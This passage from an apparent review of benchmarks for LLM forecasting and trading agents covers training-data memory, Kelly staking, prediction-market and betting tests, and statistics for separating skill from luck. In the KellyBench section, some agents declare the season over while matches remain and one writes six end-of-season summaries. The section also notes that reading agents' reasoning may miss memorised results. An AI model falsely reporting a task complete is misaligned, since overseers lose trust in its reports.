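One response is to keep adding new events, as Ye and colleagues plan to do with Hindcast. But its Reddit archive ends on January 31, 2026, so unless someone extends it, forecasts for a contract that closes in December 2026 would have to rely on ten-month-old discussions.

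Wang instead keeps the old period but reports additional scores. If a model's cutoff falls inside a period, the benchmark also scores the run from the cutoff onwards, and it separately lists results from periods the model may remember. Wang cautions that a difference between the scores before and after the cutoff doesn't by itself show how much is due to memory and how much to skill.

The results of Li, Li and Cong illustrate the problem. Claude Opus 4.1, with an estimated cutoff of March 2025, had a Brier score of 0.211 on questions settled by the end of 2024 and a better one, 0.183, on questions settled from June 30, 2025. It is hard to see how remembering the outcomes could have made its forecasts worse. Qwen2.5-32B, whose cutoff is October 2023, also improved, from 0.231 to 0.210, so the older questions were probably harder. Subtracting Qwen's change from Claude's gives

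(0.211 − 0.183) − (0.231 − 0.210) = 0.007.

If memory had helped Claude, this number should be negative. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen may also remember some of the older questions, which go back to 2021. Still, it gives no sign that memory helped Claude.

This seems to conflict with *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, but the two studies used different questions. Li, Li and Cong drew theirs from more than 600,000 Polymarket contracts, many of them probably obscure, while questions in Metaculus tournaments tend to be about widely reported events. If that explains the difference, a model's memory is much more likely to affect a replay of a presidential election than a replay of daily temperatures in New York.

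Memory can also change which model ranks first. Li, Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on questions from the last quarter of 2024, with a Brier score of 0.136 compared with 0.204 (lower is better). Those questions came before DeepSeek's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, with about 0.21 compared with 0.23.

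Some models remember more than others, so a comparison can be unfair even if it uses only events from before every model's cutoff. All the models in Wang's memory probe had cutoffs after 2022, but their correlations with that year's stock moves ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.69 for GPT-5.6 Luna, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.52. Wang recommends publishing such results next to the trading scores. Researchers can't simply use them to correct a model's return, though, because GPT-5.6 Luna had the best recall of 2022 and still lost more money that year when it could see the names and dates than when it couldn't.

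## Turning a forecast into a bet

An agent that forecasts well can still lose money, because its profit depends on where its forecasts differ from the price, which of those differences it trades, and how much it stakes. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) object to measuring forecasting ability by trading profit because, they say, profit reflects timing, position sizing and appetite for risk as well as accuracy.

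Suppose an agent forecasts 100 events whose Yes contracts all cost 50 cents. Eighty are political events that each have a 50% chance, so the price is right. The other 20 are about the weather, and each has a 70% chance. The agent forecasts 70% for every event. Its expected Brier score is 0.274, worse than the market's 0.250, because it is wrong about politics. But if it trades only the weather contracts, it pays 50 cents for contracts worth 70 cents on average, an expected profit of 40%. If it spreads its money equally over all 100 contracts, the expected profit falls to 8%.

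An agent can forecast better than the market and still lose money. Suppose a second agent also faces 100 contracts at 50 cents. On 90 of them it forecasts 59%, which is correct. On the other ten it forecasts 65%, but the true chance is 45%. Its expected Brier score is 0.246, slightly better than the market's. However, it trades only when its forecast differs from the price by at least ten percentage points, so it skips the 90 contracts it forecasts correctly and buys the ten it gets wrong, losing 10% on average. A large disagreement with the price may come from the agent's error as well as the market's.

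Even on a single contract, the more accurate forecast can lead to the worse trade. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, give the example of an event that has a 60% chance of happening, with contracts priced at 50 cents. A forecast of 45% has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 90% (0.26 compared with 0.33). But a trader who uses the 45% forecast buys No and loses an average of 10 cents per contract, while one who uses the 90% forecast buys Yes and gains an average of 10 cents.

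### How much to stake

In 1956 John Kelly published a rule for choosing the stake that makes an account grow fastest over many bets. For a contract at price c that the trader believes has a probability p of paying out, the Kelly stake is the fraction

f = (p − c) / (1 − c)

of the account. If p is no higher than c, the trader doesn't buy.

With p = 0.70 and c = 0.60, the stake is 0.10/0.40, or 25% of the account. A win multiplies the account by about 1.167, and a loss multiplies it by 0.75. Because gains and losses compound, the right quantity to average is the logarithm of these multipliers. If the true probability is t, the expected log growth per bet is

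t × ln(1 + f(1 − c)/c) + (1 − t) × ln(1 − f).

The table shows the result for three stakes, first if the trader's 70% is right and then if the market's 60% is right.

| Stake (% of account) | Growth per bet if the true chance is 70% | Growth per bet if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 (half Kelly) | +1.6% | −0.5% |
| 25 (Kelly) | +2.2% | −2.3% |
| 50 (twice Kelly) | −0.7% | −10.5% |

If the trader is right and wins the expected 35 of 50 bets, staking the full Kelly amount each time nearly triples the account. If the market was right and the trader wins only 30, the account loses about two-thirds of its money. Halving the stake slows growth by about a quarter if the trader is right, and slows the shrinkage by about three-quarters if the market is right. Betting twice the Kelly stake shrinks the account even when the trader is right and every bet has a positive expected profit.

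Traders who are unsure of their probabilities therefore often stake a fraction of the Kelly amount. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, cite Bill Benter, who did this when he bet on Hong Kong horse races with a statistical model. They also give a formula that connects staking with accuracy. For an agent that bets the full Kelly stake at fair prices, the expected log growth per bet is

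D(t‖c) − D(t‖p),

where D measures how far a probability is from the true one, t. The account grows only if the agent's probability is closer to the truth than the market's. In this special case accuracy and profit can't part, provided that accuracy means log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.

They diverge in practice because agents skip some contracts, choose other stakes and pay fees. The first agent above, which was wrong about politics, would make 8% if it staked the same amount on each of the 100 contracts. If it instead bet the full Kelly stake on each contract in turn, it would typically end up with less than 1% of its money.

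### A football season with one account

KellyBench tests both forecasting and staking. The agent starts with £220 and bets on the 2023–24 English Premier League season over 120 matchdays, one at a time. It can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or on whether a match will have more than 2.5 goals. Grady and colleagues rescale the results to a starting balance of £100,000.

The agent has four betting tools, which show the matches and odds, place a bet, show the balance and move to the next matchday. Seven more let it write and run programs on a computer with no internet access. It starts with match results since 1993 and player statistics since 2008, and receives new data after every matchday. Its task is to build a statistical model of football, find odds that look wrong and decide how much to stake. One run takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls, and a run with GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000.

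The odds include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so an agent that bets at random loses about 5% of what it stakes. Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each. A positive number in the last column means the agent's probabilities were less accurate than the bookmaker's on the bets the agent placed.

| Model | Average return (%) | Best run (%) | Worst run (%) | Average bets | Log loss minus market's |
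|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9 | +34.1 | −32.9 | 115 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2 | +21.5 | −44.7 | 202 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6 | −14.3 | −100.0 | 221 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0 | +33.7 | −100.0 | 360 | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6 | −77.7 | −100.0 | 178 | +0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. The agents have to bet on every matchday, but they can bet just a penny. An agent that bet a penny each matchday would have lost at most £1.20 of its £220, which is better than any of the five averages.

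All five models were less accurate than the market, and the least accurate lost the most. Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to weak forecasts and say that poor staking increased them.

The staking errors were often failures to carry out a plan. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly stake, but nine runs used no principled way of setting stakes, and seven contained code for the Kelly stake that the agent never used to bet. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function to calculate a quarter of the Kelly stake, couldn't get its tool calls to run it, and then accidentally bet about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on Burnley against Luton.

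Luton was also hard to forecast because the club had last played in the top division in 1992, so the league data contained none of its matches. In 22 runs the agent had no general method for newly promoted teams. One GLM-5 agent noticed that its apparent advantage on Luton came from missing data and stopped betting on the club, but kept betting on the other two promoted teams. In eight runs the agent declared the season over while matches remained. One Kimi agent wrote six end-of-season summaries.

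Agents that kept updating their methods lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for those that never did. This doesn't show that updating helped, because the fully adaptive runs Grady and colleagues describe came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two best models. In a more direct experiment, Claude received the 52-point checklist that experts had written to grade how sophisticated the strategies were. Its score on the checklist rose to 55.0%, from 29.5% in comparable runs, and it lost an average of only 0.7% over three runs. Giving it more than 30 research papers, or running it in Anthropic's own coding software, didn't help.

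Grady and colleagues also gave two people a week each to build betting models. One, who had two years' experience with football models, gained 5.1%, and the other, a deep learning researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. Both did better than every language model's average return, but the first person made only 39 bets and, according to their own model, had a 38% chance of losing money. A standard football model published in 1997 lost 15.4%, which was better than three of the five language models, though Grady and colleagues write at one point that it beat all five.

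### A season the models may remember

The 2023–24 season ended before the training cutoffs of all five models, so their training data may have included the results. Grady and colleagues blocked internet access, told the agents to follow a rules-based strategy, and threatened to ban them and take their money if they bet on intuition. They also read the agents' reasoning to check for violations. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, but that it had to base its decision on a reliable model, and it did so.

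Grady and colleagues conclude that the instruction was sufficient. The written reasoning is weak evidence for this because, as *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found, forecasts can benefit from memory that the reasoning never mentions. Memory could also influence how an agent designs a betting model, even if the agent never mentions a match. The season had 3.28 goals per match, against a historical average of 2.67, and only 82 draws instead of the usual 97 or so. An agent that vaguely remembered this could leave out the usual adjustment that raises the predicted probability of a draw.

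The results are better evidence, because an agent that used remembered scores should have beaten the bookmaker's probabilities, and none of the models did on average. As with FINSABER, the losses still count against the agents, but a future model's profit on this season would be hard to interpret. Grady and colleagues plan to switch to a live version once models start to do well.

### The same forecasts under five trading rules

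In KellyBench, forecasts and stakes vary together. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates them by replaying one agent's saved forecasts under different trading rules. The agent, Raven-Agent, had traded real money on Polymarket, and its archive includes the prices and probability estimates from the time of each decision.

Raven-Agent ranks contracts by expected return per month,

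(p/c − 1) × 30 / days to settlement,

so an expected 10% in ten days ranks above an expected 20% in 60 days. It then stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount. Ordinary code outside the language model rejects trades with out-of-date prices, low confidence, too few contracts on offer or too much money already on the same event. The model can't override these limits, just as it couldn't override the 15% cap in *Prediction Arena*.

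The table compares five rules on the same forecasts. The edge is the agent's probability minus the price.

| Rule | Trades | Staked ($) | Return on stakes (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every contract with a positive edge | 58 | 580 | −10.7 | −24.7 to +3.2 |
| Same contracts, stakes proportional to edge | 58 | 580 | −55.5 | −71.8 to −29.2 |
| $10 if the edge exceeds 5 points | 48 | 480 | −9.3 | −25.1 to +6.8 |
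| $10 if the trade passes Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | 420 | −4.7 | −20.6 to +11.5 |
| Raven-Agent's checks and its own stakes | 42 | 820 | +15.9 | +3.8 to +30.0 |

The agent's forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329. It would have scored better by forecasting 50% every time. When it staked in proportion to the gap between its forecast and the market price, it put most of its money on the largest gaps and had lost more than half of its money by the end. But the same forecasts made a profit under Raven-Agent's full set of rules.

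The last two rows contain the same number of trades after the same checks, so the stakes must account for the change from a loss of $20 to a gain of $131. The reason they helped is less clear. Raven-Agent's stakes grow with the edge, but they also grow with the contract's price, because the Kelly formula divides the edge by 1 − c. With an edge of ten points, Raven-Agent stakes four times as much on a contract at 80 cents as on one at 20 cents. The profit may therefore only reflect how well expensive contracts did in this sample. Repeating the same 42 trades with stakes proportional to the edge would help show whether the Kelly formula made the difference or the checks had already removed the worst errors.

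Forty-two trades is also a very small sample. The intervals treat each trade as independent, although one piece of news, such as a jump in the oil price, can affect several contracts. Wang and colleagues added 90 trades from an earlier version of the agent. With $10 stakes, the combined 132 trades returned 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%. This larger sample can't confirm the main result because it contains no rejected trades with which to test the checks, and because the paper leaves out the stakes from the earlier account, which was about 100 times larger.

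One archived trade shows how strongly the Kelly formula responds to a forecast. In March 2026, No cost 34.6 cents on a contract about whether crude oil would reach $100 by the end of the month. Raven-Agent gave No an 82% chance. The full Kelly stake was

(0.82 − 0.346) / (1 − 0.346) ≈ 72.5%

of the account, and the quarter stake was 18.1%. If the market was right and the agent made many such bets, the full stake would shrink the account by an average of about 42% per bet, compounded, and the quarter stake by about 3%. The agent's notes also mention that the order book disagreed with the listed price, so part of the 47-point edge may never have been available.

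### Rewarding the right answer

Training a model to forecast more accurately can reduce its profit. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or move sideways the next day. The model received daily prices, trading volumes and technical indicators. They trained it first on labelled examples and then with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

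The trained model classified days more accurately than the original but earned a lower return in simulated trading. In *Beyond Forecasting*, the most accurate version lost 14.8%. Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which ignores how far the price moves. For example, an agent that gains 1% on each of six days and loses 3% on each of four is right 60% of the time but loses about 6% overall.

This explanation is plausible, but the result comes from one small model and one asset. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports the opposite result for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on prediction-market questions. The model's probabilities became much better calibrated, so events it called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time, and its simulated bets on Polymarket returned an estimated 10% or more. The type of forecast may explain part of the difference, because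 a trader can compare a probability with a contract's price but can't tell from the label "rise" how much a trade is worth.

### One bet per forecast

Several benchmarks turn each forecast into a separate bet, which avoids the complications of managing an account. In one of these, Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues collect forecasts on Kalshi events before their outcomes are known. Every model receives the current market prices and the same news, which GPT-4o finds. For each contract, a fixed rule bets $1 on Yes or No, whichever has the higher expected return according to the model's probability. The rule places a bet even when that probability is close to the market price.

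The published results cover 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025, and 23 models, counting different reasoning settings separately. No model broke even. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best Brier score, 0.184, and got back 94.3 cents per dollar. Claude Opus 4.1 was tenth by Brier score and had the best return, 98.2 cents. GPT-4o had the second-best return, 97.0 cents, but was 16th by Brier score among 24 forecasters, including the market itself.

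These differences are uncertain because a dollar buys 50 contracts at 2 cents each, so one winning long shot can offset dozens of losing bets. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.1 runs from about 89 cents to $1.08. Yang and colleagues also apply the rule to the market's probabilities, which returns 89.9 cents. Only two of the four leading proprietary models in their main table, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, beat this return, although the paper says such models do so consistently.

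Yang and colleagues show that the all-or-nothing rule is best only for a trader who doesn't mind risk. A trader who wants to maximise log growth does best by splitting the dollar between Yes and No in proportion to the forecast. With a forecast of 70% and a price of 60 cents, the trader spends 70 cents on Yes and 30 cents on No, and ends up with about $1.17 if the outcome is Yes or 75 cents if it is No. The Kelly stake of 25% on Yes gives the same results, because buying both sides is equivalent to keeping part of the money in cash.

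*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) uses a recorded order book and lets models skip events. Seven models made 36,165 predictions from prices, offers and news saved for Polymarket contracts from February 6 to 12, 2026. The software buys a contract if the model states a confidence of at least 0.6. It stakes $10 times the confidence, buys from the cheapest offers first and holds to settlement.

Gemini 3 Flash was right more often than MiMo-V2-Flash (75.0% of the time compared with 62.1%) but returned less (6.2% compared with 17.6%). The other five models lost money. MiniMax-M2.5 and Trinity-Large had almost the same accuracy (42.6% and 42.7%), but MiniMax-M2.5 lost 25.2%, the most of any model, while Trinity-Large lost 9.2%. Like the win rates in *Prediction Arena*, these accuracy figures don't account for the price paid.

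The trading rule also ignores the price. If a model is 80% confident in a contract that costs 90 cents, the software buys it, although the model's estimate implies an expected loss. If a model gives a 10-cent contract a 30% chance, the software doesn't buy it because the model's confidence is too low, even though the contract is a bargain by that estimate. The prompt includes an instruction to look for good value, but the software doesn't enforce it.

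Cheng and colleagues don't report a Brier score, which compares forecasts with outcomes. They say prediction markets offer no reliable reference probabilities, but the score doesn't need any. Without it, PolyBench can't show whether MiMo forecast better than Gemini or just had a few more winning long shots. Some trades returned more than 1,000%, and for the two profitable models the standard deviation of returns per trade was roughly 50 to 100 times the average. Both models' returns also shrank with larger stakes, because the orders used up the cheapest offers.

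### Four models at the World Cup

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), four AI assistants chose their own stakes in simulated bets on the tournament's 104 matches. About 24 hours before each match, they searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss, and could bet up to $100. The Brier scores use the original scale from 0 to 2.

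| Model | Brier score | Bets | Staked ($) | Return on stakes (%) | Bets against the market favourite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 73 | 1,519 | −18.1 | 58 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 104 | 6,305 | +10.3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 55 | 1,471 | +8.0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 103 | 8,660 | +3.7 | 14 |

The bookmaker's odds scored 0.4688, slightly better than all four models. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and Claude and Grok had almost identical Brier scores, but their returns differed by 28 percentage points. Grok nearly always backed the favourite and staked more when it was more confident. Claude usually bet on draws and underdogs whose odds looked too generous, and tended to stake more on less likely results.

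Claude bet where its forecast differed from the price, as the Kelly formula recommends, though Ding and colleagues describe its results as a failure of betting discipline. The approach failed either because Claude's disagreements with the odds were mistaken or because favourites had an unusually good tournament. Teams with an implied chance of about 62% won 78% of the time, and betting $100 on the favourite in every match returned 10.0%, about the same as Grok's return. More upsets could easily have reversed the ranking of the four.

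The odds are another weakness, because they were mostly opening odds from one bookmaker and some may have changed before the models bet. A model that read about an injury the day before a match could still bet at odds set before the news.

The stakes in this test give some evidence of how models size bets, whereas Prophet Arena and PolyBench fix bet sizes in advance. But none of the three tests requires an agent to manage an account. Each bet has its own budget, so a run of losses doesn't reduce the money available for the next one. Agents can't sell before settlement, and they can hold many bets that depend on the same event. Kimi's £114,000 mistake would have cost at most $100 under the World Cup rules, and Kimi could have bet another $100 on the next match.

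A good result in such a test therefore doesn't mean an account would have grown. An agent that buys contracts at 60 cents when their true chance of paying out is 70% makes an average profit of 16.7% on each dollar staked, and a test with separate budgets would report that figure. If the same agent managed an account and staked half of it on every bet, the account would shrink over time, as in the last row of the Kelly table.

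## Separating skill from luck and market exposure

A test with realistic fills and no leaks can still give a lucky agent a high score. The agent's return may also come mostly from holding stocks while the market rose. Researchers need a different check for each problem, and both checks need more data than most trading tests collect.

### The error of a short run

A Sharpe ratio from a few weeks of trading is only an estimate of the ratio the agent would have over a very long period. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived formulas for how far off such estimates tend to be. If daily returns are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error of the yearly ratio is about

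√252 × √((1 + S²/2) / n),

where S is the daily ratio, n is the number of daily returns, and 252 is the number of trading days in a year. S is usually small, so the error is close to 1/√T for a test of T years. The true ratio will usually lie within two standard errors of the estimate.

GPT-4.1 had the best stock result in LiveTradeBench, the 50-day live test by Yu and colleagues, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.64. Fifty days give only 49 daily returns, so the standard error is about 2.3 and the 95% interval, −1.8 to 7.1, extends well below zero. The account's 6.3% gain is no more conclusive. An account with the same volatility and no expected gain would make at least that much about one time in eleven, and Yu and colleagues ran 21 accounts.

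An agent with a true ratio of 1, which most fund managers would be happy with, needs about four years of trading before its expected result is two standard errors above zero. Even then, half of such agents would fall below that threshold through bad luck. Detecting 80% of them takes about eight years. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 papers on trading agents. Ten used real market prices and gave full dates, and in eight of those the longest continuous test lasted less than a year.

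The formula is an approximation, and the error is larger for a strategy that usually makes small gains but occasionally loses a lot. Lo also shows that multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 gives the correct yearly ratio only in special cases, such as when each month's return is unrelated to the previous one. But the formula works well for the stock accounts in rta-bench-1, the replay by Wang. Wang estimated the error by redrawing each account's daily returns at random many times, and the typical 95% interval was 3.9 units wide, the same width the formula gives for a one-year test.

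Comparing two agents on the same days is more precise, because they share most of the market's ups and downs. If Nvidia falls by 4% and both agents hold it, both lose money, but the difference between them hardly changes. For two agents with similar volatility whose daily returns have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference between their yearly ratios is roughly

√(2(1 − ρ) / T).

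Over LiveTradeBench's 50 days, the standard error of the difference between two accounts' annualized Sharpe ratios is about 3.2 if their returns are uncorrelated, but only about 1.0 if the correlation is 0.9. Ledoit and Wolf (2008) recommend a bootstrap for such comparisons, which resamples the returns many times to see how much the difference varies.

LiveTradeBench's stock ranking is weak evidence even with this extra precision. The 21 Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.63. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.72 if the returns of every pair of accounts had a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible because the accounts could only buy the same 15 stocks. The whole ranking could therefore be luck. If the correlation were 0.98, chance would explain only about half of the spread. Publishing the accounts' daily returns would help settle this by showing the actual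 correlations.

### How many settled bets a test needs

Prediction-market tests have a similar problem. Suppose an agent keeps buying Yes contracts at 50 cents when the true chance is 53%. It makes an average profit of 3 cents per contract, but each contract gains or loses 50 cents. For the expected profit to reach two standard errors, the number of independent bets has to be

N = 4 × 0.53 × 0.47 / 0.03² ≈ 1,100.

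An edge of 10 points would need only about 96 bets, but an edge that large is much harder to find.

Zhang and colleagues ran six Kalshi accounts in Prediction Arena, with 700 settled positions in total, or about 117 per account. If those positions were independent bets of equal size at prices near 50 cents, an account's edge would have to exceed about nine percentage points to be more than two standard errors from zero.

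Most of the positions weren't independent, since they depended on the weather in a few cities. If bets come in groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent bets. For example, suppose an agent makes ten bets on each of 110 central bank meetings, on questions such as the size of the rate change and the reaction of mortgage rates. If the correlation within each group is 0.5, the 1,100 bets are worth only 200 independent ones. For a Prediction Arena account, 117 positions in groups of five with the same correlation would be worth 39, and the smallest detectable edge would rise from nine points to 16.

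Related bets can also offset each other. An agent that buys No on several temperature ranges for the same day can lose on at most one of them. Researchers don't have to estimate each correlation if they treat all the bets on one event or one day as a single cluster when they calculate the error.

### Taking out the market's return

A longer test reduces the role of luck but doesn't show whether an agent earned its return by choosing well or just by holding stocks. Suppose Treasury bills pay 4% in a year, SPY returns 14%, and an agent with a market beta of 0.5 returns 10%. An investor with half their money in SPY and half in bills would have had the same beta and made 9%, so the agent's alpha is only one percentage point.

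Wang estimates alpha with a regression on four factors:

r − b = α + β₁M + β₂S + β₃G + β₄W + e,

where r is the account's daily return, b is the return on Treasury bills, and e is the noise. The factors are returns that an investor could earn without choosing individual stocks:

- M is the return of SPY minus that of Treasury bills.
- S is the return of small companies minus that of SPY.
- G is the return of the Nasdaq-100 minus that of SPY, which measures a preference for growth stocks.
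- W is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers, known as momentum.

The regression finds the betas that best fit the account's daily returns, and α is the average return they leave unexplained.

None of Wang's 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the largest was 1.79 standard errors from zero. A typical run's alpha had a standard error of 7.2% a year, so it would have had to reach about 14% a year to be significant. With that much noise, it would take about 23 years to detect a true alpha of 3% a year, which would be an excellent result for a professional fund.

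Averaging all the runs gives a more precise estimate of alpha, −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang calculated this interval by resampling the 18 combinations of model and period, because repeated runs of one model in one market aren't independent. The interval may still be too narrow, because different models in the same market are also affected by much of the same luck.

In the median run, exposure made up 78% of the return, counting the size of each part and ignoring its sign. For example, if the market contributed +6 points, growth stocks −1.8 and alpha −2.2, the market and growth stocks together would make up 7.8 of 10 points, or 78%, although the account beat Treasury bills by only 2 points.

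Alpha in this regression reflects changes in how much stock the agent holds, as well as which stocks it picks. Suppose an agent holds SPY in a month when it falls by 10%, then sells and misses a 10% rise the next month. The regression gives it a beta of 0.5 and an alpha of −5% a month, although it never picked an individual stock. Wang's agents made this mistake in 2020. They had sold most of their stocks by the market's low in March and still held only 42% of their money in stocks at the end of June, after most of the rebound. This probably explains part of the negative alphas that year, which averaged −8.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and −9.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash in the blind runs.

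A change in market exposure can also look like better trading. In a pilot experiment with three models, Wang added four risk rules to the prompt, including an instruction to hold at least 30% cash in uncertain markets. Returns rose by an average of 7.3 points, and the rules helped in eight of nine pairs of runs. When Wang repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna and two seeds per period, the same rules lowered returns by an average of 7.5 points, with an interval from −23.1 to +6.2. The rules raised returns by 12.6 points in 2022 but lowered them by 25.5 in 2020. Simply telling the agent to keep 30% of its account in cash had almost the same effect in those two years (+11.9 and −21.4), so the rules seem to have worked mainly by making the agent hold less stock.

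### Chinese stocks and larger models

Zhu and colleagues used a different method in KTD-Fin, their replay of Chinese stocks with names and dates hidden. For each day, they split every stock's return into three parts:

stock return = common return + style return + residual.

The common return is the same for every stock that day. The style return depends on nine characteristics, such as the stock's recent momentum and volatility. The residual is the part of the stock's return that these two don't explain. An agent's selection alpha, as Zhu and colleagues call it, is the sum of the residuals of the stocks it held, weighted by how much it held of each.

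They tested ten models from January 2024 to April 2026. The table shows five of them, with each part as a percentage summed over the whole period.

| Model | Total | Selection alpha | Style | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +0.2 | +16.6 | +35.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | −0.7 | +29.2 | +41.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | −14.9 | +11.8 | +40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +23.4 | −38.5 | +23.6 | +38.3 |
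| Kimi K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | +22.0 | +32.1 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the ten agents whose selection alpha was not negative. Zhu and colleagues conclude that market and style exposure largely explain the agents' returns. This is true of the profits, but the differences between agents come mostly from selection. Selection ranged over 78 points, compared with 17 for style and 13 for the common part.

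Zhu and colleagues publish no intervals for these alphas, but their measure of each portfolio's concentration allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty. If the part of a typical stock's return that the factors don't explain has a volatility of 40% a year, Claude's selection alpha has a standard error of about 6 points over the whole period. Kimi's is about 18 points because it held far fewer stocks. The difference between Claude and Qwen could therefore easily be chance, but Kimi's alpha of −77.8 is too far below zero for bad luck alone to explain.

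Poor stock picking may not fully explain Kimi's result, however. The nine characteristics all come from prices and trading volumes, and none represents an industry. If an agent bought mostly property developers and the whole sector fell, the regression would attribute much of that loss to poor selection.

### Would random stocks have done as well?

Scoring each trade separately provides much more data than one return per run. Wang scored 9,101 buys and sells by comparing each stock with SPY over the following days. After 20 trading days, the stocks the agents bought had beaten SPY by a statistically significant 1.01% on average, but the stocks they sold had beaten it by 0.94%. The gain on the purchases is therefore weak evidence of skill, since both groups came from a list of today's largest companies, most of which had done well.

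Comparing each choice with a random one removes this advantage. For every trade, Wang replaced the stock with a random one from the same sector and kept the day and direction. He did this 1,000 times for each run and recorded what percentage of the random versions the agent beat over five days. An agent with no skill would average 50, and the 91 runs averaged 54. Even if the runs were independent, chance alone would typically move that average by about three points, so 54 is weak evidence of skill at best. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six ranked below the 5th. Chance alone would put four or five in each group.

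Wang also replaced every holding in each run's portfolio but kept the daily weights. The agents' returns ranked 48 on average against portfolios from the same sectors and 55 against portfolios from any sector. Their choice of sectors may have helped slightly, but their choice of stocks within sectors didn't.

The news scores in the agents' prompts help explain this. Each prompt gave every stock a score based on the tone of its recent headlines, and all five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with higher scores. But the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with the stocks' performance relative to SPY over the next five days, so buying on them was about as good as choosing at random.

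This test can't rule out a small edge either. The average trade trailed SPY by 0.10% over five days, with an interval from −0.30% to +0.09%. A gain of 0.09% every five days would add up to about 4.5% a year if an agent could earn it on its whole account.

### Seeds and simple rules

In Wang's experiment, two runs of the same model in the same period with different seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average across all three periods, and about 4.7 points apart in the published runs for 2026. The average returns of the best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

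Most of this variation probably comes from randomness in the models' answers. The seed isn't the main cause. It only determines which codes replace the company names in the blind runs, and when Wang reran models with the same seed, their results still differed by an average of 5.4 points. Small code changes between the two sets of runs may also have contributed.

A gap of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Telling apart two models whose true averages differ by 3 points would then take about 19 runs of each. With three runs of each, the difference would have to be about 7.5 points to be detectable.

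More runs don't make up for a short test period, though. Xu and colleagues point out that rerunning an agent shows how much its own randomness affects results over that period but doesn't test it in a new market. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and ten other trading policies with ten seeds in every setting, but only in three kinds of synthetic market, which the paper acknowledges are too few to support a significance claim about markets in general.

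An agent that beats an index is also less impressive if a simple rule does better. Wang tested a trend-following rule that trades when moving averages of a stock's price cross. It gained 67.4% in 2020 and 19.0% in 2026, more than any of the agents. The rule uses no news, costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time.

However, this was the best of five simple rules in those two years. In 2026, the other four returned between −6.5% and +4.9%, less than the averages of four of the six models in their blind runs. In 2022, the trend rule lost 5.9%, more than five of the six models. The rule also benefited from a list of companies that had survived and grown, because it held rising stocks for months. It is a useful baseline for these tests, but nobody choosing a rule in January 2020 could have known that it would do best.

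### The best of many tries

Trying many versions and reporting the best one is a problem for agents, as it is for simple rules. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts combined with three memory settings, which makes 12 versions. Five runs of each produce 60 results, so a team that reports the best single run chooses among 60 options rather than the 12 it would have if it picked the version with the best average.

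Suppose none of the versions has any skill, their results are independent, and the test lasts a year. The best of the 12 will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 on average, and the best of the 60 about 2.3. Real versions usually resemble each other and trade the same market, which reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

None of the papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed corrects for the number of versions tried. One of them, FinMem, chose its risk setting by comparing returns in the test period itself. This may partly explain why FinMem's published gain on Tesla shrank when other researchers repeated the test, although they also used different models.

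The simplest way to guard against a lucky winner is to choose a version on one period and test it once on another. If that isn't possible, researchers can calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with the highest one expected from luck alone across that many tries. The calculation needs the length of the winner's return series, the shape of its return distribution, the spread of Sharpe ratios across all the versions, and an estimate of how many versions were independent.

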